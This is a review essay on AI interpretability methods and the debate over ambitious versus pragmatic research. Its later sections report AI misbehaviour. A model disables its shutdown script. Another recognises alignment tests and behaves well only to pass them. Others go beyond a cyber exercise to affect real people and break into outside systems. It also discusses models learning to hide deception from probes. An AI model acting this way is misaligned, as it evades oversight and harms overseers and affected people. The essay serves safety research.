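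To check the answers, the researchers used models with known secrets. In one test, versions of Gemma gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The word never appeared in the prompt, so the oracle could not have copied it. The oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of four auditing tasks. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong without expressing uncertainty, and that their answers don't reveal a mechanism.

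More realistic tests went much worse. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found that about half of the answers in one set were too vague to be useful, for example that the model was "uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific and wrong. When the model was working on a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the oracle mentioned eggs laid by hens. When asked what answer the model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept saying 10 or 12, whatever the problem.

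Even a correct answer may not come from the model's internal state. Because oracles learn to predict nearby words, they can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. To test for it, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing, then made it process the same words either way. Its internal state should have differed. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact.

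In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text alone. This and other changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They also found that some earlier results had underestimated the original oracle. On a test for sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, it had answered "no" almost every time and so had 50 percent accuracy. But its relative confidence in "yes" and "no" separated sycophantic cases from the others fairly well, with a score of 0.83 where chance is 0.5.

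Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the oracle the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47 percent of the time. When at least eight of ten answers had to agree, the oracle answered only 19 percent of the questions but was right on 94 percent of those. This is an easy way to catch random guesses, but it can't catch a mistake the oracle makes every time, as it may have done with the number 10. It is also hard to know what to conclude when an oracle doesn't mention a concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, in which a fine-tuned oracle fails to report a particular concept even though the activation contains it.

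### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which are scarce for a model's internal computations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for known answers by training two models together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards texts that lead to an accurate reconstruction. The trained pairs' reconstructions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

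The researchers could test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme about a carrot, the description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model switched to endings such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description captured something the model used, though the edit often failed.

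The descriptions also contain false details. For example, one may correctly identify a dynasty but name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Further training doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that early training on Qwen3-8B improved every test score, but the descriptions later became worse at revealing the method behind a maths answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. A description can score well on reconstruction by repeating the input, which tells an auditor nothing new. Reconstruction is therefore an unreliable measure of a good explanation, as it was for sparse dictionaries.

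Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones in a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the main objective so that a description must narrow down the range of activations it could refer to, rather than lead to a single best guess. This kept the descriptions useful and slowed the growth of unsupported details. With either change, running the method on every token of a long transcript still takes too much compute.

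### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no second language model. It translates an activation into a ranked list of words the model is inclined to output, immediately or later. Shone and Dunlap used it to read the output vectors of neurons.

To build one, researchers measure how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final layer's stream at that token and every later one. They average the results over many tokens and prompts:

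$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual final step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over prompts separates what an activation represents from how one prompt uses it. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "basketball" by 2 on each of three prompts, and the score of "Chicago" by 3 on one prompt and 0 on the other two. The average increases are 2 and 1, so the lens lists "basketball" first.

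Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested the lens on problems with known intermediate steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the order the calculation produces them. The researchers then replaced the direction for one number with the direction for another. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, so the model was calculating with these values. If the swap had only pushed the model towards a particular number, both swaps should have had the same effect.

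However, the part of an activation that the lens can express as a few words never accounted for more than 10 percent of the activation's variance. The lens misses routine computations in particular. For instance, the model can start a new line at the right place without the character count showing up in the lens. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either. The lens can also only produce single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome this by scoring whole phrases against an activation.

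In one case the lens led an auditing agent to the wrong conclusion. An early version of Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The agent saw nothing specifically Russian in the lens before the word "vodka" and concluded that the model had not taken the user for a Russian speaker before that point. But natural language autoencoders had found signs earlier in the message that it had. The model also still answered in Russian after researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

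*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests with several languages and misspelled words worked, but those with arithmetic and poetry failed, possibly because the replication had mistakes or the model was weaker. The reviewer expects many false positives and thinks the lens is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

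The lens takes little compute to build. It needs roughly one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, so 25 prompts and a 5,000-dimensional stream would need about 125,000 passes. The reviewer's team built a rough version for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 chips, using only four prompts.

In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. Some tokens contribute very noisy measurements to the average used in the original lens. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and learns a weight for each, which mostly means discarding the bad groups. It also uses the less noisy backward pass from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. The result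 is still one matrix per layer, so using it takes no more compute.

### Whether scale is now the easier half

Cammarata bets in the October essay that if agents can describe a neuron, test the description and revise it, then explaining millions of neurons only requires paying for more agents. Some evidence beyond Goodfire's neuron descriptions supports this. The reviewer of the Jacobian lens found that a coding agent could reproduce the method fairly well from the paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a natural language autoencoder and asked them to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

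This argument supports the second diagnosis only if the units are already good. If they aren't, automation repeats their flaws millions of times. For example, dictionary entries that have gaps because of feature absorption will all get plausible labels. And because two training runs can produce largely different dictionaries, even perfect descriptions of one dictionary would leave out much of what the other contains.

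Errors in the descriptions also multiply. If 95 percent of labels are right and the mistakes are independent, a circuit of 20 units has only a 36 percent chance of having every label right, and 165,000 of 3.3 million poles would be mislabeled. Describing connections is harder still. The 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder form about 450 trillion pairs, and describing them all at half a cent each would cost more than $2 trillion. Agents would have to ignore some connections, and the work on interference weights suggests that nobody yet has a good rule for choosing them.

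More checking can reduce these errors, but only if the checks are independent. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of auditing tools took its reference answers from natural language autoencoders, so a lens's correct reading could have been marked wrong because an autoencoder's claim was false. A judge that reads the same passages as the describer can also repeat the describer's mistakes. Interventions are a better check because the model's response doesn't depend on the describer's interpretation. They take more work, though, and someone has to specify in advance what the description predicts.

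Until a description passes such a check, it is better to treat it as a hypothesis. Even an unverified hypothesis can be useful. In the case of the Russian answer from Opus 4.6, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user's supposed native language, which led the researchers to examine the training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English from other languages, paired with answers still in the original language.

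## What each view matters for, and whether a full account is needed

A fallible hint was enough for researchers to trace Opus 4.6's Russian answer to its training data, because they could check the hint against that data. Other uses of interpretability require much more, so the importance of the dispute between better units and more scale depends on what people want explanations for.

### What different uses require

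The hardest aim is to show that a model has no hidden harmful tendency, for example before a company lets it work unattended on the company's own research computers. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model would sabotage such work. The auditor examines a share $c$ of the model's computation and would notice the tendency with probability $c$. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of sabotage is still

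$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{0.1\,(1-c)+0.9}$$

This probability falls from 10 percent to 5.3 percent if the auditor has covered half of the computation, and to 0.11 percent at 99 percent coverage. At 0.01 percent coverage, which is Hilton's upper limit for how much anyone understands of top models, it falls only to 9.999 percent. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the auditor recognises the tendency on seeing it, which gaps from feature absorption could prevent. Ruling out a tendency therefore takes both high coverage and trustworthy units.

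Behavioural tests have a similar gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models detecting that they were being tested. Good behaviour in a test can't settle which explanation is right, and the difference matters because a model that behaves well only in tests could be dangerous elsewhere.

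Detecting a known problem takes much less than a full account of the model. DeepMind's probe for harmful requests needed labelled examples and one direction in one layer. The researchers didn't have to know what the other layers did, and they could measure the probe's errors on new prompts.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without using any internal unit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The model had been told that it would shut down if it requested another problem before finishing them all. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down". The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it couldn't reconcile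 the shutdown with its instructions to finish the problems. When they added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They concluded that it had been confused. That seems likely, though a model with a weak preference for staying on might also obey a clearer order.

Anthropic used a similar external method to look for incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. It needed wide coverage of the transcripts but did not require analyzing the models' internals.

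The search could establish what the models did, but not what they believed. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration. How worrying the incident is depends partly on whether a model believed this when it broke in. Lindsey considers such questions natural for interpretability, and one good measurement might answer them.

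Steering can work with a single unit, even if the rest of the model remains unexplained. In an experiment Anthropic described in a November 2025 update, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would give. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to keep attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent.

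### Where each diagnosis would send the money

Someone who thinks interpretability needs better basic units would pay theorists to develop new ways of dividing networks, test them on small models with known mechanisms, and put off describing large ones. Anthropic worked in roughly this order in 2023. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the team's work as laying a foundation by resolving superposition, and treated scaling as a later challenge. Someone who thinks the field needs methods that scale would hire engineers and buy compute for agents that describe and test every neuron in a current model.

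Failure would be easier to detect in the second bet than in the first. At the prices assumed earlier, agents could describe all of Qwen3-32B's neuron poles for about $660,000. If neurons are poor units, the descriptions should fail to predict what the model does on new inputs, and the funder will have learned this for a fairly small sum. A new decomposition method, by contrast, can succeed on small models for years before anyone discovers whether it works on large ones. This is a reason to try the large-scale neuron work soon, provided the tests are demanding enough that poor descriptions would fail them.

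For detection and steering, funders have a third option of paying for good labelled data and simple probes. Both diagnoses matter less here, because a direction can be imperfect and still work.

### Two leading teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Nanda, who leads the team, had already lost confidence in that goal. In *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the "robust guarantees" some people want.

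The team's experience with dictionaries was an important reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how well they traded reconstruction error against sparsity. Nanda and colleagues say that in the first six months they learned little about whether dictionaries could make any activation interpretable, because nobody knew how low the error had to be. They learned far more from practical tasks, where the results were often poor. They still think dictionaries are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but a researcher with a clear target does better by building a dataset for it.

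They now begin with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in a model, one group can train an aim into a model and another can try to discover it without being told what it is. The choice of task matters a great deal, because a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

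The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning. It advises researchers who are exploring without a task to stop after a set period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task on which their findings help. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time, but they think too many researchers are attracted to it, given how soon very powerful AI may arrive.

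Anthropic's announcement of 3 December 2026 emphasizes new needs more than disappointment with old methods. Developers mostly monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, and Lindsey expects this to become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind's shutdown investigation would have been much harder with a model that wrote down less. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate and explain to the public.

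The team is keeping some basic science on how models think and how their training generalises to new situations. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the announcement, mentions work on the global workspace, emotion concepts, introspection and personas. It also reports that Anthropic doesn't yet consider monitoring internal activations reliable enough to be the main defence, although this monitoring can catch problems that other monitoring misses.

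The two teams work somewhat differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking final results but not very helpful for guiding the research. His team tends to pick an interesting behaviour and try many tools on it until someone understands it.

### What interpretability has contributed so far

Potts (August 2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability still had no safety success story. His example was an extremely sycophantic version of GPT-4o. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as was publicly known, nobody had traced the cause to a circuit or particular weights.

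By December, Nanda and colleagues had a candidate. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Lindsey's team changed the model's activations $h$ by subtracting a steering vector:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction associated with recognising a test, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Subtracting the vector raised the rate to about 8 percent. This isn't the model's true rate of misalignment, because the change only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have had other effects. But the original rate of zero was clearly misleading, and Anthropic found that out before releasing the model.

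The table compares this case with others from the past two years.

| Problem | Method | Unit | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 recognised its alignment tests | Steering | One direction | No steering; dictionary features | Measured misalignment rose from 0 to about 8%; dictionary features did no better |
| Haiku gave wrong answers after a harmful framing | Steering | One dictionary feature | No steering | Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93% |
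| Harmful requests to Gemma | Probe | One direction | About 20 dictionary features | The probe did better on unfamiliar prompts |
| A deliberately misaligned Claude model | Natural language autoencoder | Whole activations | Agents with other tools | Agents found the root cause more often |
| Gemini disabled its shutdown script | Reading its reasoning and changing the prompt | None | The original prompt | Gemini always complied |

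Comparing neurons before and after further training has also helped an auditor find faults that other researchers had planted. The Sonnet audit is the best evidence of practical value among these cases, because it concerned a model about to be released and a problem nobody had planted. But the reported comparison is between steering and another internal method, so it doesn't show that steering was better than making the tests more realistic, which is an obvious alternative.

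None of these successes required a full account of a model, and most used a unit that is easy to find, so they support the pragmatic programme more than either diagnosis. They do not show whether the same methods would work on a problem nobody suspected, because in nearly every case the researchers already knew what behaviour they were trying to explain or detect.

### The objection that networks are too complex

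Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that the whole aim of mechanistic interpretability is mistaken. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which a huge number of parts interact weakly and together produce behaviour that a few of them would not. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain what someone did by measuring each neuron's contribution. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences affected the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a model's decisions to be simpler.

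They also argue that an advanced model is probably too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, someone could presumably build a far smaller model that worked as well. A short explanation will also tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often where a model becomes dangerous.

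Their third argument is the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier, but a 2020 study found that some maps hardly changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the months of work on Chinchilla and the disappointing results with dictionaries. They want funders to scale back mechanistic work and fund research that starts from high-level patterns. Their preferred approach, representation engineering, finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. When DeepMind's team announced its pivot, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

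The argument about unusual cases is the strongest of the three, and it applies to Goodfire's neuron descriptions. But representation engineering has the same weakness, since a direction for honesty comes from a set of examples and may fail in situations unlike them. If unusual cases rule out a safety guarantee for bottom-up methods, they rule it out for top-down methods too.

The size argument is less convincing. Engineers can find the cause of an operating system crash by reading the relevant parts of the source code, without keeping all of it in mind. An enormous explanation of a network could be useful in the same way if people or agents could search it.

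Potts responds to the general point about complexity by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. He adds that complexity hasn't discouraged biologists. This gives some reason for optimism, since researchers can rerun a network and change any number in it, which no biologist can do with an animal. But the explanations may still be too long to use.

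Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that models contain processes a person could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the view that models do contain such processes, but they also present it as a hypothesis. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that studying isolated pieces doesn't explain a whole system. But they think safety requires understanding the whole, and they see mechanistic interpretability as the way to do that.

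### The case for trying anyway

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's studies of GPT-4 dictionaries and weight-sparse transformers, answered the pragmatists in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each run gives a little information, and the programmer can build up a misleading picture. With a proper debugger, the programmer sees the program's state directly and often discovers unnoticed wrong assumptions. Seeing the state directly matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when an honest model and a scheming one both pass a test.

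Gao also expects understanding to last longer than practical fixes. If developers don't know why a fix works, they can't tell whether it will work on the next model, which may be very different. Someone who understands the mechanism is more likely to predict when a method will fail.

Gao thinks ambitious work has plenty of clear measures of progress, though pragmatists complain that it lacks them. One works much like Goodfire's simulation test for neurons. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers use weaker ones and can gradually make them harder. Gao also compares circuits. The GPT-2 circuit identified in 2022 for completing a sentence with the right name contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left the feed-forward layers unexplained. OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar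 complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be interpretable.

Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Studying it could reveal recurring patterns that would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. On this view, work on small models is worthwhile even if the method never scales, because partial understanding accumulates.

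Knowledge of how networks solve particular problems seems more likely to accumulate than lists of parts. There is some evidence for this in the explanation of the Dallas question, which still held when both the model and the unit changed, from Haiku's dictionary features to Llama's neurons. Labels for individual units don't carry over, since every newly trained model has different neurons. But progress isn't automatic. Anthropic's attribution graphs left out a kind of attention that researchers already understood in tiny models.

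A commenter under Gao's post raised what may be the best objection. A capable model contains far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Considering only the details relevant to each question doesn't solve this, because to be certain of an answer, the person must also know that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it, and that requires considering all the detail. Less rigorous arguments can fail because some parts of a model take over when a researcher removes another part, and some attention heads work against the model's own answer. The commenter asked how ambitious researchers' work differs from the pragmatic kind if they settle for explanations that are only fairly reliable.

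Another commenter answered that practical methods are more limited in what they can eventually achieve. Suppose a probe detects deception, and developers train the model until the probe stops responding. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may have learned to represent deception in a way the probe can't detect. Developers who understood the cause of the deception could correct it directly and would have less reason to train against the probe. This is a good reason to continue ambitious research alongside practical work, though the argument depends on that research succeeding in time.

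### Whether practical methods avoid the dispute about units

Practical methods avoid the dispute only when someone can measure success directly. A linear probe already assumes that a concept has a direction in a particular layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) points out that lenses also assume linearity and show one layer at a time, and that an accurate probe doesn't prove the model uses the information.

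Suppose a model recognises tests by two cues, artificial-sounding prompts and traces of a grading program. Each cue adds 2 to the model's suspicion along a different direction, and the model behaves carefully whenever the total exceeds 1.5. If both cues are present and an analyst finds and removes only the first direction, the total falls from 4 to 2, which is still above the threshold, so the behaviour doesn't change. The analyst might conclude that the model behaves well whether or not it recognises a test. Anthropic could see that its vector had an effect on Sonnet because the measured rate rose, but a rate that stays at zero could mean either that the model is safe or that the analyst chose the wrong unit.

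Monitoring also raises the problem of scale. A probe for one known kind of misbehaviour can read a single layer, but a monitor that serves as the main defence has to catch problems anywhere in the model, on inputs nobody anticipated, and keep working after each round of training. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, the monitor has to find more of it in the activations. Relying on such a monitor therefore requires much of the same coverage and trust in the units as ruling out a harmful tendency.

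Some critics think the pragmatic approach will also make it harder to develop the necessary understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods must compete with simple methods that don't have the same overhead, so only work that wins the comparison survives, even if it explains little. A commenter on DeepMind's post argued more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful.

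Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but report that their team disagrees about how many. They also allow proxy tasks that test understanding itself, by using an explanation to make a prediction that could be wrong. That answers part of the criticism, because an explanation can then succeed without beating a probe at detection. But such tests are still much easier to invent for behaviours people already know about. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.
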